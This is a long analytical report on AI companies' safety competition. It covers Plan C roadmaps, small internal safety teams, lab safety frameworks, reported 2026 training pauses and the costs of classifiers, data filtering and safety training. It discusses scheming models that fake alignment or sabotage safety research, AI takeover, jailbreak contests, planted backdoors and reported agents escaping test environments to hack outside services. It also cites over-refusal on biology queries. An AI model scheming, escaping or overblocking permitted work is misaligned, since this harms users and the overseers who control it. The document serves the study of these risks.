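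In a small game, ordinary people matched their rivals' risks even though only small sums were at stake, and their general attitude to risk didn't explain it. This behaviour therefore doesn't require unusual greed or a corporate culture that rewards recklessness. It seems reasonable to expect some of it from executives, who have stronger reasons to watch their competitors.

Participants in the experiment were also more likely to play safe when their rival had just done so. If companies behave similarly, one that visibly slows down might lead its rivals to show more restraint than they would out of commercial interest alone. But participants saw their rival's choice after every round, while an AI company can keep much of what it does secret from its competitors.

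## What one company, or a few of its staff, can do without outside help

A company that holds back alone has to decide when to slow down and how to use the time. Gan modelled how far one company's restraint would lower the risk, but not what the company should do with the months it gives up. Those months may be far more useful at one stage of AI development than at another. The company also needs leaders who want to hold back. If only a few employees want to, they have to find measures that nobody above them will bother to stop.

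### A careful leader with a few months to spend

Greenblatt and a co-author wrote a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for a world without the international agreement that *AI 2040* recommends. The supplement is a roadmap for Plan C, Greenblatt's scenario in which a careful company is ahead and has to manage alone. They call it a very rough draft and expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than it describes.

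The roadmap assumes that the company has a lead of 1 to 12 months, and that its leaders will make big sacrifices to avoid an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they lean towards going ahead, and will tolerate a large chance of takeover to improve their chance of winning.

The plan starts with a preparation phase, which has already begun and lasts until AI makes the work of AI research go about three times as fast. Until then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity's survival by themselves, and not useful enough to transform safety research. The end of this phase may be close. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If that figure measures the same thing as the plan's threshold, OpenAI has finished the preparation phase, though the count may include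 a lot of routine work.

In the next phase, mitigation, AI systems are capable enough that scheming becomes a serious concern. A scheming system pretends to share its developer's aims while working towards others. Systems this capable can also do a large share of the safety research, so the company has to get as much good work from them as it can while preventing them from causing damage. Greenblatt and the co-author worry most that a system will secretly plant its own goals in the next model. Their next concern is that it will sabotage the safety research it is given.

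The company stops making its AI more capable once its systems could take over both AI research and safety research if they were trustworthy. During this pause, it works on making the existing systems trustworthy. The company uses most of its lead for this but keeps some, because the systems will need time after they take over the research.

### Why the pause comes late

Greenblatt and a co-author advise a worried company to wait before slowing down, because AI will speed up safety research more as it improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can pause for six months. Pausing when its systems double the pace of safety research would yield 12 months' worth of work, while waiting until they multiply the pace by ten would yield 60. A company that keeps building at full speed while it waits keeps about the same lead over its rivals. Waiting also lets its researchers study the powerful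 systems they are worried about instead of guessing from weaker ones.

The gain from waiting is limited, however, because people have to understand what the AI systems have done before they can rely on it, and faster systems don't speed up human reading. So the roadmap's default is to pause at the level where AI could take over the research, before building anything stronger.

A late pause also depends on the company keeping control of its systems until then. Greenblatt and the co-author accept some risk of losing control earlier in return for more time at the stage they consider most important. That risk seems harder to accept after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked outside companies. Nothing catastrophic followed, so the attack doesn't refute the plan. But the plan requires a company to keep building more capable systems for some time after incidents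 like this one become possible.

The roadmap recommends slowing down sooner in some circumstances. A company with a large lead has time to pause twice. A leading company also loses almost none of its lead by slowing down if foreign rivals advance mainly by stealing its models, because they then slow down too.

### Handing over, and what happens to the rivals

At the handoff, AI systems take over almost all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. These systems can have small faults, but they must be aligned, wise and competent enough that each generation makes the next one better in all three respects. Otherwise the faults would grow as the systems improved themselves.

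People would have to judge this mainly by testing how the systems behave, and a scheming system could behave well only because it knew it was being watched. So the company would first try to rule out scheming, partly by building systems that scheme and checking which remedies work on them. Until it had done so, it could not treat good test results as evidence or improve the systems against the tests. Greenblatt and a co-author don't expect companies to manage this deliberately. They think companies will increase capability too fast and then hand over too late because of a misplaced wish to keep people involved, by which time humans will be too slow to follow what is happening.

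Even a successful handoff leaves the competitors a few months behind and still building. The roadmap has four ways to deal with them:

- The leader gives them a safety method cheap enough that they choose to use it.
- The leader's AI systems stay ahead of everyone else's indefinitely.
- Governments stop the competitors or make them use the safe method.
- The leader sabotages them, which in the extreme case means taking over the world.

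Regulation requires a government, which Plan C was meant to do without, and sabotage would be an attack on other companies or countries. A single careful company can therefore get through the dangerous period without an agreement, but its success afterwards depends on staying ahead, which works only if the alignment tax is low.

Greenblatt and the co-author write that misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimate of about 45% for Plan D, which ought to be worse. The co-author may be more pessimistic, or takeover may be the most likely single outcome and still have a probability below 50%. They recommend Plan C as the best use of very limited time, even though they don't think it is safe.

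Greenblatt and a co-author also describe a more drastic choice, which they call self-immolation. The company stops increasing capability, lets its rivals overtake it, and puts everything it has into safety research that the new leader could use. Giving up the lead would also show governments and competitors that the company meant what it said about the danger. Greenblatt and the co-author doubt that any chief executive would agree to this, but they find it quite plausible that people will later see it as obviously the right thing to do. One weakness is that the new leader might not use the research, but they warn that this objection is very convenient for a company that wants to stay in front.

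All these choices depend on the size of the company's lead, which it may not know. A commenter on a related essay pointed out that developers keep some of their capabilities secret, so it is hard for one to tell how far ahead another is. A company that believes it has a six-month lead but has only two months could lose that lead partway through the pause.

### Ten worried employees

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris imagines a much worse starting point. The company's leaders occasionally talk about the dangers of AI but don't take seriously the possibility that their own systems are misaligned, and only about ten employees do. Shlegeris thinks this could easily happen, either because the leading company is careless or because several companies are tied for the lead and at least one of them is careless.

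Shlegeris contrasts this with a very cautious standard, under which a developer would want less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get around the safety measures. He doubts that even responsible developers will meet this standard under competitive pressure. The ten employees can't come close to it and can only try to make a careless company less dangerous.

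Like many start-ups, the company in this scenario lets people get on with projects they care about. The ten can do quite a lot as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. That leads Shlegeris to two requirements:

- The measures must be cheap, because the group will have only a small share of the company's computing power.
- They must place very little burden on colleagues, because the company will remove anything that makes someone else's job harder.

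The group can still use complicated methods if the complexity stays inside the group. Shlegeris is therefore more interested in techniques that ten people could run by themselves than in better ones that would need the whole company to change how it works.

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's computing power, but commenters disputed this figure. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten would get 1% in an equal split. Greenblatt had argued for a higher figure, since some of the group's projects would be useful for other reasons too, such as training a model to give forecasts and advice. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google, guessed 0.3%. Safety teams need less computing power than teams building new models, and a company that doesn't care about misalignment will value their work less than other teams' work. OpenAI once promised its superalignment team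 a fifth of the computing power it had at the time, spread over four years. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than that, and OpenAI had not kept even that promise.

Real costs give some idea of what these budgets would buy. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. If the ten employees paid that price and spent their whole budget on monitoring, they could cover the following amounts:

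| The group's share of the company's computing power | Model use it could monitor, as a share of the company's computing power |
|---|---|
| 3% | 15% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% |

They would need a much cheaper system than OpenAI's, or would have to watch only the few activities that worried them most. The 20% figure is an average for one company's methods, and OpenAI says the cost varies a lot between uses.

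Shah did not consider the exact share very important, because a group could do useful safety work even with 0.3%. The more serious objection was that safety work burdens colleagues. Shah wrote that "approximately zero useful things" make nobody's work harder. Another commenter agreed, because people in a hurry get something barely working and move on, so any later change risks breaking it. Even asking a colleague how a system works takes up their time, and in a fast-moving company of more than a thousand people, information doesn't spread well unless somebody makes an effort.

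One reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, so Shah might be generalising too far. Shah also made an exception for checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact, which the group could do while inconveniencing some people, but probably not many. This would be easier still if the checks also produced something the company wanted. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that a few measures would remain possible. Shah's objection rules out most of the others on a safety researcher's list.

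The choice of people also matters. Shah expected little from ten randomly chosen safety researchers, and Greenblatt agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Other commenters described ways the group could lose its influence altogether. The company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they keep causing trouble. Or, if AI does most of the work, a small trusted circle might build the most advanced systems without telling anyone else.

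Shlegeris usually advises safety staff to stay at a company that has few of them, although Anthropic has enough that one more would make less difference. Many have left such companies. Shlegeris's impression is that they mostly found the work unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. A commenter counted about six people who strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. Those who left may have learned from experience how little a small group could change, which would make their departures evidence against the plan. But someone who left to do better research elsewhere may never have tried to introduce safety measures that need few resources from the inside.

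When several careless companies are about equally advanced, Shlegeris advises each group of staff to focus on preventing its own company from causing a catastrophe. Researchers elsewhere can publish work that helps everyone, but they can't change what happens inside that company.

### Written promises and the clauses about rivals

Most leading developers have written down what they will do as their systems become dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing organisation METR, lists nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

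OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Because the whole process is internal, its strength depends on the people running it.

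*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that relaxing its rules won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

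There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, keeping a similar model off the market protects hardly anyone. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because one company's uncontrollable system doesn't make a second one harmless. If every company promises only to be somewhat more careful than its most careless competitor, that competitor sets the standard for all of them.

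The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a similar exception. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It no longer promised to stop whenever its safeguards fell short, but kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

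That commitment comes close to Plan C's assumptions, since it applies only when Anthropic is in the lead and worried about the risk. It gives no protection when Anthropic is level with its rivals or behind them, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. A limited promise may still be worth more than a sweeping one that everyone expects the company to break. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is leading and how large the risk is.

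### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research that let them execute code or reach the internet, then allowed the work to resume piece by piece. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

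On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, but Fortune (2026) noted that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI said the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing the model within days. The framework permits this if the safeguards are good enough, so the release broke no promise. Still, the time from the slowed release to the launch was about a month, at the low end of the lead that Plan C assumes.

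The August pause did not fix the problem. OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again in September, and the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The company stopped training its latest models again, from September 20 to October 1 according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and its expectation that it would need to pause again.

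OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the cancellation delayed OpenAI by less than two months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the Reuters report, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

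These decisions show that a company in an intense race will sometimes stop profitable work for safety reasons, even when no law requires it. But OpenAI used both pauses mainly to repair security, so they don't show that a company would carry out the Plan C pause, in which it would stop increasing capability for most of a six-month lead even if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

For about two weeks in August, two rivals made different choices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI slowing down just after Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. If the difference had lasted longer, it might have shown how much a company loses by holding back while its closest competitor carries on.

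But on September 2, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also temporarily stopped some advanced training. Anthropic may have been imitating OpenAI, since people who play racing games tend to copy their rival's last move. But Anthropic was also worried about attacks by rogue agents, so it would have had reason to pause even if OpenAI had not. Outsiders cannot separate the two explanations.

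The incidents also made restraint less of a competitive disadvantage than usual. Several other AI companies had disclosed that their models had gone rogue, and lawmakers were pressing all the labs to slow down. A company that pauses falls less far behind when its competitors are dealing with similar trouble. OpenAI also had its own reasons for restraint. By September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), employees had resigned, former researchers' warnings had spread widely, and a shortage of computing power had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI said its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but this is hard to test because the company faced so many pressures at once.

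The shelving of GPT-6.1 is somewhat better evidence of voluntary restraint, because the reported reason was a failed internal test rather than a public incident. But the decision became public during the second pause, when releasing a model with known alignment problems would have been unusually embarrassing. None of the 2026 cases involved a company holding back for months with no recent incident while its rivals went ahead.

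OpenAI now wants a common rule. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. The company said that its pause in training and evaluation had hurt it competitively. It knows the extent of that harm better than any outsider, but it would also benefit from a rule that slowed its competitors.

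## Lowering the cost of safe AI

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 cost the company time. Other safety measures cost money or make the finished product worse, and a racing developer can bear some of these costs more easily than others. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early assistants and later moved to Anthropic, divides the alignment tax into three parts:

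- Performance tax: the aligned model does worse at some task than an unaligned one would.
- Development tax: alignment takes researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate a model's answers.
- Time-to-deployment tax: it takes weeks or months to turn a newly trained model into one that is aligned well enough to release.

Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, it uses twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the extra answers come to 30%. (Leike's own figure is 40%, apparently because it counts the first answer too.)

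Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model OpenAI made it from. Aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about the same effort. The delay from alignment was nine months for GPT-3 and fell to about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

Companies that sell similar models risk the most when safety measures reduce performance. Leike thinks even a 10% reduction might be too much for them to accept, because customers can switch easily. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used, though other differences may explain this.

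In a race, delay is harder to make up for than lost performance or added cost. A company can buy more computing power to make up for lost performance and hire more people to develop a safety method, but if it has a two-month lead, it can't make up for a four-month delay. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes between performance, cost and date. It rates one approach, training the most advanced AI systems to have human values, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not competitive on date, because it is probably hard to get right. Such an approach could produce an excellent system too late to be useful to a company in a race.

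A performance tax can also be expressed as a delay. Gan's model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If a safety method raises the computing power needed to serve the same customers by a fraction T, the company's computing power will grow by that fraction in 6 × log₂(1 + T) months. A tax of 100% therefore delays the company by six months, a tax of 10% by about 25 days, and a tax of 1% by less than three days.

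### When a developer will pay

Suppose a safety method prevents an expected loss of 10, for example by removing a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Society gains if the method costs less than 10. But a developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss saves itself 1, so it will pay only up to 1. In general, a developer that bears a share s of a loss L will adopt a method without being made to if

cost < s × L

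Methods that cost between 1 and 10 are worth using, but no developer acting alone will pay for them. If a method costs 4, the developer spends 4 to save itself 1, while everyone else gains 9. A law or an agreement could get the method used. So could research that lowers its cost to 0.8, because the developer would then gain 0.2 by using it and wouldn't need anyone else's consent.

Without coordination, a large cut in the cost of a safety method can be worth less than a small one. For example, cutting the cost from 4 to 2 changes nothing because developers still won't use the method, while cutting it from 1.2 to 0.8 gets the method adopted and society gains 9.2.

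Part of the method's cost may depend on whether rivals also use it. Suppose the method costs 0.6 to run, and a company that uses it alone also loses 0.7 in sales to rivals that don't. If the company would accept a cost of 0.6 but not 1.3, it will refuse to use the method alone but would accept a rule requiring everyone to use it. It can therefore honestly call for regulation while refusing to adopt the method before its rivals do.

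Developers also go by their own estimates of the danger. A developer that thinks the expected loss is 1 rather than 10 will pay no more than 0.1. Without a rule requiring it, a method will spread through the whole industry only if it is cheap enough for the least worried developer.

### Screening questions and answers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed costs for one kind of safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained smaller AI models to block requests and answers that could help someone make weapons. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden topics and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

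The researchers wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. After an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody had gotten it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it as a product.

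Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons alone that needed less computing power. It used 23.7% more than the unguarded model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (about 19 in a sample of 5,000), an increase Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. It blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The human attackers had tested only the prototype, which used more computing power, so the results don't show that one system could both keep computing use low and withstand those attackers.

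A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the classifiers stronger while using far less compute. They first replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. This made disguised requests easier to catch but took 50% more compute than the previous generation. They then added a small model that checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which reduced compute to 28% of the previous generation's.

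Finally, the researchers replaced the small model with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier for a second check.

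The final system needs 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds slightly less than 1%, consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The overhead has fallen from well above the level Leike considers prohibitive to well below it.

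In a month of background testing on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic compares this with the older system's original 0.38%, but a retuned version of the older system in the same paper refused only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's comparison suggests. The new system also resisted attack best, with one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. With so few weaknesses found, some of that difference could be chance.

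### Fable 5

Anthropic's more recent models show how much these costs depend on what a company blocks. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reported Anthropic's early estimate that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. It also reported that another company, Vals AI, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

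These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and a weaker answer is better than none. But the performance tax on Fable 5 was close to total for a biologist, even though the average user barely noticed it.

Anthropic accepted this because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. It had also chosen a larger safety margin than for earlier models, blocking more harmless requests to be surer of catching harmful ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin for the next model, Fable 5.1, because that model was better at cybersecurity.

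Better classifiers make a given level of protection cheaper, but more capable models may need more protection. The computing cost has fallen a great deal, but each new model could refuse more harmless requests if developers keep widening the safety margin.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They first searched each document for terms from a list and kept the roughly 92% that had too few to need a closer look. They then used a small language model to select which of the rest to remove.

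This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the whole run lasted about a day and a half on 80 chips. The share should be smaller for larger models. A model ten times the size needs about ten times as much computing power to train on the same text, but filtering that text takes the same amount.

The researchers compared their filtered models with an identical one trained on unfiltered text. On a harder version of a standard biology test, which used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their performance outside biology did not measurably decline. Further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text didn't fully restore the knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps. This durability matters most for open-weight models, whose trained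 parameters anyone can download and modify.

Filtering has a serious gap, because a model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone pastes a document containing it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues were able to block this with a second safeguard, but nothing they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the document. Their models were also less capable than others of the same size, and they tested knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions.

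### Safety training and reasoning

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples or rewarding good answers. Early results suggested that this reduced the model's other abilities very little. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) recounts how InstructGPT lost some ability on standard language tests in 2022, and OpenAI recovered most of it by mixing ordinary training text back in. Another 2022 study found that training with human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat worse at standard tests but made larger ones better.

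Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, reopened the question. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of harmful questions and suitable responses. They tried two sets of examples, one with short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and another with long reasoning. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

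| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the development tax was negligible. But training on short refusals nearly halved the model's accuracy, so it scored lower on these tests than it had before it learned to reason. Training on long reasoning examples reduced accuracy less but also gave much less protection. On another model, the long examples lowered the score on a science test by eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

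Much of this damage turned out to be avoidable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that ordinary training changed far more of the model than it needed to. A language model is largely made up of big tables of numbers. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a developer leaves each table W alone and adds a restricted correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

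Here α scales the correction, and B and A are thin tables whose shorter side, the rank r, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary training can adjust all 25 million numbers, whereas a rank 1 correction has only 10,000 numbers to adjust.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-1 safety training made models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, while keeping their reasoning close to the original level. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also favours low-rank safety training and treats the lost ability as a kind of forgetting. Other remedies in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) include freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and using shorter examples.

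But Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only whether models refused plainly harmful questions, not whether they withstood jailbreaks. They think LoRA works here because refusing is a simple change to a complicated ability, so the result may not extend to other cases. The advantage disappeared on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason.

Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in a model's reasoning performance from its level before safety training, and proposes a three-stage training method meant to avoid it. This definition doesn't count needless refusals, so a model could have no safety tax by this measure and still annoy its users with them.

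*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) shows that the measured alignment tax depends heavily on the choice of test. After training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers found no detectable loss in extracting information from text, a loss of about 3.5 points in producing structured data, and a loss of 30 points on a routing task. A company that tested only the first task would miss the losses on the other two.

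### One-off and recurring costs

A developer pays for filtering once per model, but pays for classifiers every time somebody uses the model. If training reduces a model's accuracy, that loss also persists for as long as the model is used, even when the training took ten minutes.

| Method | Compared with | One-off cost | Recurring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, 2025 | The model without classifiers | Building the classifiers | 23.7% more computing power, 0.38% more refusals |
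| Classifiers, 2026 | The model without classifiers | Building the classifiers and probe | About 1% more computing power, 0.05% of requests refused |
| Filtering | A model trained on unfiltered text | Less than 1% of training | Weaker knowledge of the filtered subject |
| Full safety training | The same reasoning model beforehand | 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips | 7 to 31 points of reasoning accuracy |
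| Low-rank safety training | The same reasoning model beforehand | Less than full training | Little or no loss of reasoning |

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and $5 billion running it. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their main filter would use 0.83% of the training budget, which here would be a one-time cost of $8.3 million. The 2025 classifiers would cost nearly $1.2 billion in computing power, and their successors about $50 million.

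One-off costs weigh more on small companies. A cost of $8.3 million is about 8 cents per user for a company with 100 million users, but more than $8 per user for a company with a million. But somebody else can pay much of a one-off cost. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, published their filtering code. A developer can now use their method without having to invent it or sign any agreement. Outside research can also lower a recurring cost, but the developer will still have to pay the rest.

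Filtering training data has another advantage in a race, which is that it's harder to undo. A company under pressure can switch off a classifier in an afternoon to save money or please customers. To restore knowledge it filtered out, it would have to find the right text and train the model again. The drawback is that the company has to decide whether to filter before training, when it doesn't yet know how dangerous the model will be.

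### Hidden misalignment

Nearly all these measurements concern failures that people can recognise, such as an answer that explains how to make a weapon. A scheming system might give perfect answers in every test, so it is much less clear what preventing scheming would require.

Some evidence suggests that the cost could stay manageable. Canale models the effort needed to keep one kind of failure below a fixed level as

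B = aNᵅ

where N is the size of the model and a and α are constants for that kind of failure. If α is less than 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In a reanalysis of public data on small language models, the computing power needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as N to the power 0.60. A model 100 times larger would need about 16 times as much, so safety would take up a smaller share of a budget that grew in step with the model. In tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort to correct false answers hardly changed with size, and the effort to correct risky stated attitudes grew as N to the power 0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to say whether it was below 1.

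Some of the tools might also carry over to misalignment. Probes take very little compute to run, and they read a model's internal workings instead of relying on what it writes. Sharma and colleagues expect that developers could adapt their classifiers to misalignment by rewriting the constitution.

The case against starts with another test, in which Canale planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five model sizes. Misalignment that arises by itself might be easier or harder to remove than a planted backdoor. But the test shows that a remedy that needs little training can depend on somebody first finding the problem, which a scheming system would try to prevent.

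The cheap methods may also be cheap because their targets are simple. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which can emerge even when the relevant text is removed. A hidden aim is also a tendency, so filtering may not prevent it. Low-rank training succeeds at teaching refusals because refusing is a simple change, and nobody has shown that making a model honest about its aims is equally simple.

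Tests on small models can underestimate how fast the effort needed to make a model safe grows with its size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the total effort for a model of size N is 10N^0.5 + 0.1N^1.2, where the second term comes from a rare kind of failure. At N = 1, the second term is only 1% of the total, and the total grows roughly as N^0.5. At N = 10,000, it is 86% of the total, and the total grows faster than the model. Canale proves that mixtures of this sort always bias estimates from small models downwards. In Canale's own tests, the effort to correct false answers and risky attitudes grew faster among the larger models.

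Leike expects current methods to stop working once models do things that people struggle to evaluate. Monitoring AI agents already seems to take more computing power than screening chats for weapons-related content. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, compared with roughly 1% for Anthropic's classifiers. This suggests that 1% is too low a figure to plan with, though it doesn't prove that catching misalignment takes 20 times as much computing power, because the two companies were checking for different things with different methods.

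The adoption rule makes hidden misalignment even harder to address. Developers can see misuse, and victims may sue over it. But a company whose models pass every test may think a method against scheming would prevent little loss, and will then spend little on it, even if the danger is large.

A good detector would probably take little computing power to run, since probes already do. Testing whether it worked would be the larger burden, because that takes experiments and time. Greenblatt's Plan C sets aside two to nine months for safety work, while 1% of computing power is equivalent to less than three days by the earlier conversion. Most of the burden of preventing hidden misalignment may therefore be delay, which is the hardest burden for racing companies to accept.

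Lost performance would matter less if AI systems did much of this research themselves, because those systems wouldn't have to compete for customers. In Leike's example, the research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, so even if safety precautions made it eleven times as expensive, it would cost only 11% as much. The results would still have to arrive before the dangerous systems did, so Leike recommends starting as early as possible.

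## Making the safe method the one competitors choose

A developer acting alone will adopt a safety method if it costs less than s × L, the developer's own share of the loss it prevents. But a safety method can also affect sales. If it earns the developer an extra profit b, perhaps because customers like the product more, the condition becomes

cost < s × L + b

The earlier method, which cost the developer 4 and saved it only 1, would spread without a law or an agreement if it also brought in more than 3 in extra profit. Customers who prefer safer products raise that profit. Courts raise the savings when they make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, and a competitor that publishes a working recipe lowers the cost of using the method.

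### When safety improves the product

Some researchers think alignment can make a system more capable than an unaligned one, an effect they call a negative alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on LessWrong, uses training with human feedback as its main example. A newly trained language model only continues the text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers have people compare pairs of its answers and train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Afterwards, the main model follows instructions better and gives fewer toxic or dangerous answers.

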